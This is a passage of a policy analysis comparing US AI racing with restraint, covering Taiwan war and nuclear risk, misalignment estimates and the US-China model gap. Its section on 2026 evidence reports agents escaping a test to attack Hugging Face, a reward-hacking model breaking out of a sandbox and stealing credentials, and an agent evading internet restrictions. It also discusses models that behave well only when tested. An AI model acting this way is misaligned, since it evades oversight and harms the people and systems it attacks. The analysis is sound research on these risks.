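### Deterrence and shared dependence

Racing could also make war less likely. China's leaders already fear that an invasion would fail, and they would have more reason to if racing gave the United States better intelligence, cyber weapons and drones. Racing might also make Washington more determined to fight for Taiwan, because the US AI industry relies on the island.

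However, a growing American advantage makes an attack in 2032 less attractive than one in 2028, which gives a Chinese leader who is determined to take Taiwan a reason to hurry. The advantage still makes war less likely if China would rather wait indefinitely than risk defeat. ODNI's view that Beijing has no fixed timetable and would prefer to avoid force supports this possibility.

Deterrence also depends less on American AI than on whether the United States would use its forces at all. The Straits Times reports that since his trip to Beijing in May, President Trump has held off approving an arms package for Taiwan worth about $14 billion, which he calls a "negotiating chip". Chinese planners might learn more about American intentions from this delay than from advances in American AI.

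The case for shared dependence is that neither country will wreck factories that both need. In an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Sherry Hsiao argues that Washington should use this to persuade Beijing that stability is good business. The argument was stronger when both countries relied on Taiwan to a similar degree. As China learns to manage without TSMC, racing raises America's stake in peace but does little to raise China's, and China is the country that would start the war. Shared dependence is therefore a weak reason to expect racing to prevent a war, though it may be a good reason to sell China some chips.

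### Would a faster race be a clearer one?

In the RAND collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the danger lies less in AGI than in the long period before it arrives, when governments know that something powerful is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's forces and had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A faster race would shorten it. Most crises escalate because each side misreads the other, so AGI, once it arrived, could help prevent wars by forecasting how a rival would react to a blockade or sanctions.

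Kreps's conclusion depends partly on the assumption that governments can tell roughly how advanced their rivals are from published tests, the size of training runs and data centres' energy use. But a race gives each side a reason to hide these things. She accepts that a country may put itself at a disadvantage by opening up if its rival does not, and that China might prefer secrecy. Mutual restraint with inspections would provide the openness she wants without the speed of a race.

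She also places full AGI 15 to 30 years away. If she is right, racing might shorten the dangerous period by a decade. Miles Brundage, whose chapter follows hers, expected that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If AGI is a few years away, racing shortens the period by perhaps a year or two. Brundage also thinks the hurry would lead to accidents and crises.

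Clearer information doesn't always make war less likely, either. If China could see that American AI was a year from dominance, a preventive attack would be at its most tempting. Kreps is probably right that two evenly matched countries are safer when they know it, but when one is about to pull far ahead, some uncertainty about its lead may help prevent a war.

Still, she is right that the length of the dangerous period matters. Suppose that racing leads to AGI in five years, with a 3 per cent risk of war each year. The total risk is 1 − 0.97⁵, or 14.1 per cent. If restraint cuts the yearly risk to 2 per cent but takes seven years, the total is 1 − 0.98⁷, or 13.2 per cent. The war difference is then less than one point, even though the yearly risk is 50 per cent higher under racing. Over five years, the total risk under restraint would be only 9.6 per cent, and the war difference would be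 4.5 points, close to the base case.

This includes only wars that happen before AGI. It favors racing only if AGI makes the world safer, for example because the United States becomes too strong to challenge or because better forecasts prevent mistakes. If the years just after AGI are the most dangerous, racing only brings them sooner.

### A war that comes first for other reasons

China may attack Taiwan before either government takes AGI seriously. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that AI forecasters tend to overlook this because they assume that any war over Taiwan would be about AI. China is building invasion barges and practising landings with civilian ferries for reasons unrelated to AI. Its leaders may think they have only a few years before slower growth and an ageing population weaken the country, and Xi, who was 72 when the post appeared, may want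 to take Taiwan in his lifetime.

The post disclaims expertise on China and calls Manifold's 22 per cent estimate for 2027 a bit high. The argument has also weakened somewhat since officials began to expect a later invasion. It is strongest for people who think AGI will take until the 2030s, because that leaves more time for an ordinary war.

A war of this kind affects the comparison mostly because it would happen under both policies. Suppose it has a 12 per cent chance, and that racing adds a 6 per cent chance of war in the worlds that are still at peace. Racing then raises the total chance of war by 0.88 × 6, or 5.3 points, instead of 6. But restraint may also leave more time for an unrelated war to happen. If racing adds no risk of its own and the yearly risk is 2.5 per cent under both policies, the total risk is 11.9 per cent over five years of racing and 16.2 per cent over seven years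 of restraint. The chance of war would then be about 4 points lower under racing.

That result again depends on AGI ending the danger. But it shows why someone who expects a war over Taiwan for reasons unrelated to AGI should not automatically treat that fear as a reason for restraint.

### How often a war would turn nuclear

No country has fought a war against China over Taiwan, so analysts use wargames, in which players act as governments and commanders and a set of rules decides who wins each battle. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think-tank, has published two of the best-known sets. *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023) describes 24 games of an invasion set in 2026, without nuclear weapons. China failed to take the island in most of them. *Confronting Armageddon* (2024) describes 15 games of a new version, developed with the Massachusetts Institute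 of Technology (MIT), that added nuclear weapons.

Three of those 15 games ended in a nuclear holocaust. The Chinese players were most tempted to gamble on a nuclear strike to save the campaign when the invasion was failing and they feared that defeat might threaten Communist Party rule. American players did more to prevent this by offering China a diplomatic way out than by making nuclear threats.

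Three in 15 is 20 per cent, twice the base case's figure for *e*, the chance that a war turns nuclear, but a wargame does not measure that chance. Even if the 15 games were a random sample of possible wars, the sample is so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 48 per cent. The sample was not random, because the designers wanted to learn what pushes people towards nuclear weapons and built situations in which the question would arise. The players also knew that nobody would die, which may have made them more reckless than real leaders, or calmer than a ruler who expects to lose power and perhaps his life.

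The games also concern a war between the United States and China, whereas *e* covers every war over Taiwan, including those the United States stays out of. Suppose that the United States joins two wars in three, that 15 per cent of those turn nuclear, and that the wars it stays out of never do. Then *e* is 10 per cent, as in the base case.

Forecasts of nuclear war offer a rough check. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and experienced forecasters how likely nuclear weapons are to kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median expert said about 5 per cent and the median forecaster about 1 per cent. If a war over Taiwan had a 15 per cent chance and were the only possible cause, the experts' figure would mean that about one such war in three kills that many people with nuclear weapons, and the forecasters' figure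 would mean about one in 15. Other causes exist, so both fractions should be lower. However, a nuclear strike on a fleet at sea might kill only thousands, so it would count towards *e* but not towards this forecast.

Racing could change *e* as well as the chance of war. Rendall and colleagues worry that it would encourage governments to automate decisions about nuclear weapons, and that a country afraid of losing its arsenal would be quick to fire in a crisis. Trump and Xi's agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions would help only if both countries honoured it. In the CSIS and MIT games, the pressure for nuclear use was greatest when an invasion failed. If American AI made Taiwan easier to defend, China would be less likely to invade, but any invasion would be more likely to fail, so *e* could rise even as the chance of war fell.

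The formula uses the same *e* for both policies. If *e* were instead 12 per cent under racing and 10 per cent under restraint, the average loss from a war under racing would rise from 0.034 to 0.0388, and racing's score would fall by less than 0.001. If *e* doubled to 20 per cent under racing alone, racing's score would fall by about 0.003. Using the same *e* for both is therefore a reasonable simplification unless racing makes nuclear escalation far more likely.

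### What a conventional war would destroy

In the CSIS games without nuclear weapons, about 3,200 American troops died in a typical three weeks of fighting. China lost about 10,000 troops and most of its amphibious fleet. The United States usually lost two aircraft carriers, and the two sides together lost hundreds of aircraft. A real war might last much longer, and these figures exclude civilian deaths from the blockade and bombardment of Taiwan.

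The economic damage would reach more people. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war would cost the world about $10 trillion, or 10 per cent of a year's output, and that a blockade without a war would cost about half as much. Much of that cost would come from losing Taiwan's chips, which go into cars and phones as well as data centres.

The formula expresses these losses as a share of the value of a safe American-led future. A tenth of one year's output is a quarter of 1 per cent of the output of 40 years, roughly the remaining life expectancy of the average person alive today. Deaths on the scale of the CSIS games would be terrible but would hardly change the figure, because the world has more than 8 billion people. A conquest that ended democracy for Taiwan's 23 million people would add to it, as would decades of hostility between the two powers. The base case sets *Lc*, the loss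 from a conventional war, at 1 per cent, which leaves some room for such lasting damage.

A higher figure is defensible, but it is easy to count the same harm twice. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* warns that if leaders recognised the importance of AGI in the middle of a war, they might attack each other's data centres, start secret crash programmes and leave little room for safety research. That could be the worst consequence of a conventional war, but in the formula it belongs in the risk of misalignment, *m*. If a higher *m* in worlds at war already accounts for it, *Lc* should not rise too.

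### What a nuclear war would destroy

Estimates of deaths in a nuclear war vary much more, mainly because scientists disagree about the weather afterwards. Burning cities produce soot. If enough of it rises into the stratosphere, where no rain can wash it out, it blocks sunlight for years and harvests fail. This is known as *nuclear winter*.

Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 how many people would starve after a nuclear war. In their smallest scenario, a limited war between India and Pakistan, about 255 million people would have nothing to eat by the end of the second year. In their largest, a war between the United States and Russia, more than 5 billion would have nothing to eat. They assumed that international trade in food would stop. They did not model a war between the United States and China. China has several hundred warheads, more than India and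 Pakistan together but far fewer than Russia.

The main dispute is over how high the soot would rise. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated an exchange of 100 weapons, each about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Very little soot reached the stratosphere, and the climate changed little. Robock and others objected that the area they modelled contained too little to burn, so the fires were weaker than they would be in a dense Asian city. If Reisner's group is right, a limited nuclear war might kill millions or tens of millions of people through blast, burns and radiation without causing a worldwide famine. If Robock's group is right, there would be such a famine, and most of the dead would be in countries that had no part in the war.

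The base case assumes that a nuclear war destroys a quarter of the value. This figure, *Ln*, is an average over very different wars. Suppose that seven nuclear wars in ten stay limited and destroy 5 per cent of the value each, while the other three become all-out exchanges and destroy 60 per cent each. The average is then 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 21.5 per cent. Someone who cares mainly about the distant future might choose a lower figure, since survivors could rebuild in a few centuries, but anyone who doubts that they would ever recover should choose a higher one. For people who count only those now alive, the share who die matters most, and *Ln* could be anywhere from a few per cent to more than half, depending on which side is right in the dispute over soot.

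### Defensible ranges

| Input | Base case | Defensible range |
|---|---|---|
| War difference | 5 points | −4 to 10 points |
| Chance that a war turns nuclear (e) | 10% | 3% to 25% |
| Loss from a conventional war (Lc) | 1% | 0.2% to 3% |
| Loss from a nuclear war (Ln) | 25% | 5% to 50% |

These ranges are judgements, and the one for the war difference rests on the least evidence. Its upper end assumes that Manifold's 32 per cent chance of an invasion before 2030 is right and that racing accounts for about a third of it. Its lower end assumes that racing does not raise the risk in any given year and brings AGI two years sooner, after which the danger passes. The most likely values are probably between zero and five points, because the causes that officials and forecasters name have little to do with AI and because several of the arguments could mean that racing either raises or lowers the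 risk. The base case therefore somewhat favours restraint on this input. A higher figure would be easier to defend for mutual restraint with inspections, which would give Beijing some evidence that the United States was not about to leave it behind.

The lower end of the range for *e* fits the experienced forecasters' estimates, and the upper end is a little above the share of the CSIS and MIT games that ended in catastrophe. The loss figures depend partly on values, so better evidence could narrow their ranges but not settle them.

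*e*, *Lc* and *Ln* determine *L*, the average loss from a war. With all three at the bottom of their ranges, *L* is 0.97 × 0.002 + 0.03 × 0.05, or about 0.003. With all three at the top, *L* is 0.75 × 0.03 + 0.25 × 0.5, or about 0.15, more than four times the base case's 0.034. Most of that higher loss comes from nuclear war. Anyone who thinks war should weigh heavily in the choice therefore needs to argue that a war over Taiwan could easily turn nuclear, and that the world would not recover well if it did.

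## The added risk of misaligned AI from racing

In the base case, one extra percentage point of misalignment risk counts as much as about 29 extra points of war risk. The choice between racing and restraint therefore depends far more on how much racing adds to misalignment risk, which the base case sets at five points (20 per cent under racing and 15 per cent under restraint). Many researchers have published estimates of the chance that AI ends in catastrophe, but very few have said how much of that chance comes from racing.

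### One estimate, two opposite verdicts

Someone who gives a 20 per cent chance of a misalignment catastrophe usually means the overall chance, given their uncertainty about what governments will do. This is an average of the chance if the United States races and the chance if it holds back, weighted by how likely each policy is. The choice between the policies depends on the gap between those two chances, which cannot be worked out from the average.

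Suppose Anna and Ben both put the overall chance of misaligned AI at 20 per cent and the chance that the United States races at 80 per cent. Anna believes the difficulty of alignment doesn't depend on how fast AI is developed, while Ben believes most of the danger comes from rushing.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe if the United States races | 20.2% | 23% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it holds back | 19.2% | 8% |
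| Overall chance | 20% | 20% |
| Misalignment difference | 1 point | 15 points |

Ben's overall figure, for example, is 0.8 × 23 + 0.2 × 8, or 20. Anna's is the same, but the two would give the president opposite advice. With the base case's values for everything else, racing wins by 0.762 to 0.709 on Anna's numbers, and restraint wins by 0.807 to 0.735 on Ben's.

As with war, restraint cannot remove more risk than there is. If Anna put the overall chance at 5 per cent and was still 80 per cent confident of racing, her difference could be at most 6.25 points, and only if restraint removed the danger completely. A large difference therefore requires a high overall chance, but a high chance does not guarantee one. A comment in *Seth Herd's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, makes the related point that people with a low estimate may still want the government to end the race because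 they think that would lower the chance further.

### What researchers have told pollsters

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, runs the longest series of surveys on the subject, questioning people who have published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 352 participants in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. The team collected the latest answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026, so they predate this year's events.

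The main survey question was about the chance that future AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. In 2023 the median answer was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent. In 2024 they were 10 and 18.3 per cent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). When Grace's team pooled three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance and 26 per cent at least 25 per cent. The base case's 20 per cent under racing is close to the 2024 mean but twice the 2024 median.

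These figures are rough. About one in ten of the people invited replied, and the team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented. The answers also depend on how the question is worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 survey, gives a median of 10 per cent for a version that blamed the catastrophe on humans' inability to control AI. That is twice the median for the general question, though it should be lower, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe. Many respondents are also not specialists in the danger they are judging. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, have had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety.

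For the choice between racing and restraint, the larger problem is that none of these questions asked for separate probabilities if states race and if they hold back. The 2023 survey came closest when it asked whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, and respondents disagreed. Opinion may have changed since then. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, and almost 40 per cent wanted to slow development of the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, apparently describing the same poll, reports that more than half would slow or stop development. People who want to slow down presumably think speed adds some risk, but the poll doesn't show how much. Most of them also worried more about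 what people would do with AI than about losing control of it, so misalignment may not be their reason.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 24 kinds of risk over five years, first if business went on as usual and then if governments and companies took pragmatic precautions. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe without the precautions, and five with them. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* adds that the precautions lowered every risk but none fell below 5 per cent. A survey on racing should also compare two futures. But the precautions in this study were not a slowdown, and a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far less severe than humans permanently losing control.

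Estimates that individual researchers gave this autumn also don't show how much risk racing adds. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the overall chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Marcus Williams of OpenAI put it at 70 per cent within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Without a matching estimate for a world that does slow down, his figure is consistent with racing adding 2 percentage points of risk or 60.

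### Greenblatt's estimates

In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, set out a range of plans according to how hard the world tries to prevent an AI takeover. Plan D is roughly today's world, in which perhaps ten people inside each company are trying to put safety measures in place. Plan A is a strong international agreement with real enforcement and a slowdown. He tentatively put the chance of a takeover at about 45 per cent under Plan D and about 7 per cent under Plan A. *The current bottleneck is political will*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes his estimates.

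Greenblatt's risk estimates for Plan D and Plan A differ by 38 points, far more than the five in the base case. This is partly because he thinks a takeover is much more likely than most researchers do. Going from Plan D to Plan A removes about 84 per cent of the risk. The same proportional cut to the base case's 20 per cent risk would be about 17 points.

Even 17 points is too high for the effect of speed alone, because a world that could agree on Plan A would probably also spend more on safety research, guard its models better and apply the same rules to every company, some of which it could do without slowing down. If the slowdown accounts for a third of the improvement, the difference is about 13 points on Greenblatt's scale and 6 on the base case's. Plan A is also mutual, so the United States would gain less by slowing down alone.

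As with forecasts of war, the 38-point gap between the two conditional estimates may partly reflect whatever led governments to choose the policy. The gap would understate a strong treaty's effect if governments signed only after a frightening accident had shown that alignment was hard, and overstate it if they signed because companies were already careful. Greenblatt's figures are one person's judgement, useful mainly for showing that someone who has thought hard about the problem believes most of the danger is avoidable.

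### Why hurry should make AI more dangerous

The simplest reason racing adds risk is that it leaves less time for testing. Suppose that a new model has a 20 per cent chance of a hidden flaw that would lead to catastrophe, and that each month of testing finds and repairs 40 per cent of the remaining flaws. The chance falls to 12 per cent after one month and 4.3 per cent after three, so stopping after one month instead of three adds nearly eight percentage points of risk. Later months of testing reduce the risk by less. Going from five months to seven lowers it by only one point, so how much risk a developer adds by moving a little faster depends on how careful it was already.

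Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* describes a strategy that relies on this kind of repeated checking. Its premise is that developers can catch and correct a misaligned model even if nobody can solve alignment outright, as long as they have built and tested the safeguards beforehand. The strategy fails if all the tests miss the same problem. For example, a model that recognizes tests and behaves well only during them would pass in the seventh month as easily as in the first.

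Racing also shortens the time between the first sign of a danger and the danger itself. Suppose researchers need six months to build a safeguard after seeing a problem in a test. If the problem would take a year from that test to cause a catastrophe, the safeguard is ready six months early. If racing cuts that year to four months, the safeguard is two months late. AI that speeds up its own development could have the same effect, which is why many of this year's warnings are about it.

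*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) predicts that a race to superintelligence would make development fast and secret. Its main concern about secrecy is that the public would have no say, but secrecy also harms safety, because outside researchers cannot find flaws in a model they have no access to. Some secrecy is still useful, since protecting a model from theft keeps it from people who would be less careful with it.

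Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew so fast that no rival could catch up or interfere. If growth were gradual, other countries would build their own and keep pace. But developers are also most likely to lose control when growth is extremely rapid. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely that is, but their argument implies that people who want to race because they expect the winner to take everything should use a higher estimate of misalignment risk than people who expect steady progress. The extra risk from hurrying is probably higher too.

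### Why the difference may be smaller

Supporters of racing reply that alignment research needs capable models. This reply has a sound basis, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain fairly although they oppose racing. Researchers who study a weak system often cannot tell whether their results will hold for a much stronger one, so two extra years with today's models might teach them little about superintelligence.

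This is a good argument against slowing down too early. It doesn't show that a developer with a very capable model should hurry to build the next one, because by then the researchers have everything they need except time. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a forum summary of one plan for using that time, compares two stopping points. A developer could pause when it might no longer be able to control anything smarter, or it could continue, accept some risk of losing control along the way, and save more of its time for when AI takes over the safety work. According to the summary, the second option probably carries less risk overall, at least when a single company is slowing down without much government help.

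AI might also do the safety research itself. OpenAI once planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human and use it to align stronger systems, and Google DeepMind expects AI to improve or even replace human oversight. If that works, AI could do years of alignment research in a month near the end of the race. But AI would also speed up other AI research, which may be easier to automate because a program can measure whether a new model writes better code. It is much harder to measure whether a proposed safeguard would hold against a system more intelligent than anyone has built. The benefit to safety therefore depends on the share of AI labour that goes to it, and competition pushes that share down. For example, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for its plan in 2024 and reportedly never gave it the fifth of the company's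 computing power that it had been promised.

A careful leader may be safer than a careless follower, so a policy that makes a Chinese lead more likely also adds to the risk from Chinese AGI. Of the replies, this one most reduces the difference in misalignment risk between racing and restraint.

In the base case, the United States has a 90 per cent chance of leading if it races and a 70 per cent chance under restraint. Suppose that AGI built in a racing United States has a 19 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, and AGI built in China a 29 per cent chance. The overall risk under racing is then 0.9 × 19 + 0.1 × 29, or 20 per cent. For restraint to lower the overall risk to the base case's 15 per cent, the risk from American AGI would have to fall by ten points, from 19 to 9 per cent, since 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 29 is 15. If it fell by only three points, to 16 per cent, the overall risk would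 be 19.9 per cent, almost the same as under racing.

The argument here depends on an assumed ten-point gap in misalignment risk between American and Chinese AGI. The LessWrong post on racing China used the same gap, but nobody has measured it. If Chinese laboratories are as careful as American ones, there is no gap. If they are careless because they are racing too, American restraint could make them more careful.

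### How hard alignment is

People who think alignment is very hard tend to favour restraint, and people who think it is easy tend to favour racing. For the misalignment difference, though, the cases in between count most. *Different senses of alignment by default* describes one such case, in which AI does not become aligned by itself but a feasible mix of research, regulation and extra caution inside the laboratories is enough to prevent a catastrophe. Policy has the most to do there. The table shows one way to arrive at the base case's five points:

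| If alignment is | Chance | Risk under racing | Risk under restraint | Part of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 2% | 1% | 0.5 points |
| Hard but feasible | 40% | 25% | 14% | 4.4 points |
| Out of reach for decades | 10% | 90% | 89% | 0.1 points |
| Average | | 20% | 15% | 5 points |

Someone much more pessimistic might give the last case a 40 per cent chance and the middle one only 10 per cent. Their estimate of the risk under racing would rise to 39.5 per cent, nearly twice the base case, but restraint would lower it only to 37.5 per cent. The added risk from racing would therefore shrink from five percentage points to two.

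They could object that the table assumes a short slowdown. If alignment will take decades, a few extra years hardly help, but a halt that lasted for decades might. This is roughly why some pessimists want a full stop rather than a slowdown. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* reports that Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher compared four routes to a good outcome and preferred building the means to switch AI development off and then halting it, and says this route depends on the fewest conditions. For people with that view, racing adds almost no misalignment risk compared with a six-month delay, but compared with a lasting halt it could add most of the total risk, so an argument about "restraint" can't be settled without specifying how long the restraint would last.

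### The evidence from 2026

The attack on Hugging Face in July was larger than it first appeared. OpenAI invited two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate it. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents.

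This is good evidence about the level of risk. It shows that current training methods can produce agents that pursue a goal by means their makers would have forbidden, and that such agents can cooperate on a large scale. But a cautious laboratory using the same methods might have produced the same agents a year or two later.

According to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article, the researchers running the test from which the agents got out did not know what was happening, and later reports exposed gaps in OpenAI's testing procedures. People in a hurry leave gaps like these that more time could let them close, so the incident is some evidence that speed adds risk, though it is weak because unhurried people also make mistakes with new equipment. Since the attack happened during a test, a rule requiring companies to test finished models for longer would not have prevented it, but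 slower development, with better isolation before each step, might have.

An experiment at Anthropic suggests that rushed training could also teach models to misbehave. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* describes how researchers trained a model in an environment where it could exploit weaknesses in how it earned rewards. The model later broke out of a simulated sandbox (a sealed-off test computer), stole credentials and attacked infrastructure to complete its task. If flawed training tasks teach a model to cheat more widely, a laboratory that produces thousands of tasks without checking them properly makes its models behave worse, in addition to testing them less thoroughly. The experiment was controlled, and it does not show how many flawed tasks a racing laboratory would let through.

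After the July attack, OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported. It paused more training in September, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. It then shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which, according to Reuters, had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic's six-week delay followed in November.

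These decisions can support either side. The companies stopped without being legally required to, in a country whose president wants to win the race. So racing as American companies practise it includes some caution, and it adds less risk than it would if they ignored every warning. With GPT-6.1 Astra, testing caught the problem before the public had the model, as the bumper strategy intends. On the other hand, a company that has to stop because its models have become too capable for its safeguards is already in the situation that opponents of racing predicted. Both of OpenAI's training pauses came after agents had misbehaved, and pausing after a failure helps only if the failure is survivable.

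These delays also weaken the excuse companies often give, that they cannot slow down unless their rivals do. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind and puts the chance of extinction at about a half, told Reuters that companies exaggerate this problem and could simply stop on their own. He has in mind much more than a few weeks' delay, but neither company lost its place at the front by delaying that long.

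After giving his estimate of more than 10 per cent, Hubinger said that the risk from today's models remains low. Anthropic's February report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 had called that risk very low but not negligible. Supporters of racing can fairly conclude that the hurry of the past few years has not yet produced a system that could cause a catastrophe.

A low risk rating for one model doesn't show that racing is harmless. It measures that model's risk, not how much racing added to it, at a time when AI is still too weak to take over. Hubinger also said that researchers have no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and are not clearly on track to have one. If he is right on both points, nearly all of the difference in misalignment risk between racing and restraint depends on what laboratories do from now on, so past restraint would have reduced the risk little and future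 restraint could reduce it much more. The ratings may also become harder to trust. An analyst quoted by Insider.gr notes that OpenAI considers its latest model safer than earlier ones, but that it may be less transparent. Good test results are weaker evidence of safety when researchers can see less clearly how a model reaches its decisions.

### A defensible range

The example of the careful leader and the careless follower gives a lower limit for the misalignment difference. If restraint made American AGI no safer, and Chinese AGI were still ten points more dangerous, the risk under restraint would be 0.7 × 19 + 0.3 × 29, or 22 per cent. The difference would then be −2 points, and racing would be the safer policy even by its opponents' standard.

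Greenblatt's estimates give an upper limit on the risk that racing adds. If restraint removed 84 per cent of the risk from American AGI, that risk would fall from 19 to 3 per cent. But if China kept racing, the total risk would be 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 29, or 10.8 per cent, which is about 9 points lower than if the US raced too. The difference could approach 17 points only if both countries slowed down, and some of that would come from the extra safety work rather than the slower pace.

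| Kind of restraint | Defensible misalignment difference |
|---|---|
| Unilateral | −2 to 9 points |
| Mutual, with inspections | 1 to 15 points |

These ranges are judgements that assume a risk of about 20 per cent under racing. They would be roughly half as large for someone who accepts the survey median of 10 per cent, while someone who starts from Greenblatt's 45 per cent could defend a difference of 30 points or more for a strong treaty. The most likely values within the ranges are probably above zero, because the arguments that rushing adds risk apply to any developer, while the main counterargument holds only if China is both close behind and much less careful. The base case's five points is middling for unilateral restraint and rather low for mutual restraint. It would be too high for a delay that lasts only a few weeks or ends long before AGI.

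## The size of the American lead and what restraint would cost of it

In the base case, the United States has a 90 per cent chance of leading when AGI arrives if it races, and 70 per cent if it holds back. That difference of 20 percentage points is racing's only advantage in the formula. How realistic it is depends on how far ahead American AI is now, how long a slowdown lasts, and how much of China's progress comes from following American laboratories.

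### Four kinds of lead

A country can lead in the performance of its best models, computing power, deployment (how widely its businesses and public services use AI) or military use without leading in the others. Astral Codex Ten gives the hypothetical example of an American GPT-7 that sits in a data centre answering questions while a Chinese GPT-6 helps to run schools, optimize factories and pilot drones. The United States would be a generation ahead in models but behind in deployment and military use.

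China may be planning something like this. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want to use AI across manufacturing, health care, research and government rather than aim for AGI, and that the armed forces are looking for military uses.

Every copy of an AI model needs chips to run on, so computing power matters for deployment as well as research. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026), a researcher at the think-tank Forethought, puts the American advantage in AI computing power at about nine to one. Suppose China has one unit and the United States has nine, and each spends half a unit on research. The United States would have 8.5 units left to run AI workers, 17 times as many as China's half unit. A cap on research would therefore leave most of this advantage intact, though having chips does not guarantee that factories and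 armies will use them well.

The input *q* in the formula covers only the chance that the United States has the more capable models when AGI arrives.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests of AI into one index. Every model to top the index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

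In May 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated from its own tests that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from which tasks each model solves. DeepSeek's model scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so a 460-point lead multiplies them by about 14. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

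| Comparison | Chinese lag |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, average since 2023 | 7 months |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | 8 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2, July 2026 | 6 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 on cyber tasks, July 2026 | 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, open-weight models on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, autumn 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The two figures for GLM-5.2 come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai, a Beijing company, released the model in June 2026. Overall it was about as capable as an American model from December 2025, but at hacking it matched one from February 2026. The British figure, reported in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, covers open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight. At the start of 2025 the institute put the same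 gap at six to ten months, so China seems to have gained ground in hacking, the skill that worries security officials most.

The newest reports suggest the overall gap is growing again. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Tom's Hardware, late November 2026) gives the best American model 65 points on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese model 47, and says the lag could reach nine months. Chinese companies have been losing access to the chips they rent elsewhere in Asia, and Z.ai has reportedly postponed releases as a result.

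Estimates of the American lead in computing power depend on what is compared. Parrack's ratio of nine to one is for the two countries as a whole. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think-tank, compares the leading laboratories and finds a ratio of about 16 to one, even counting what Chinese laboratories rent abroad, according to ChinaTalk. Parrack estimates that a single American laboratory has only about 3.5 times as much computing power as its closest Chinese counterpart, because several companies share the American total.

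### Why the measurements can mislead

The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten the best American models at front-end coding in tests by the evaluator Arena. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) counted Moonshot's own published results and found that Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 tests and the newer Claude Fable 5 on only 12. Kimi K3 was well behind on hacking tasks.

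Developers publish the tests they do well on. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about two months behind. CAISI found the eight-month gap using tests it had picked before seeing the results, including some that no developer could have trained on.

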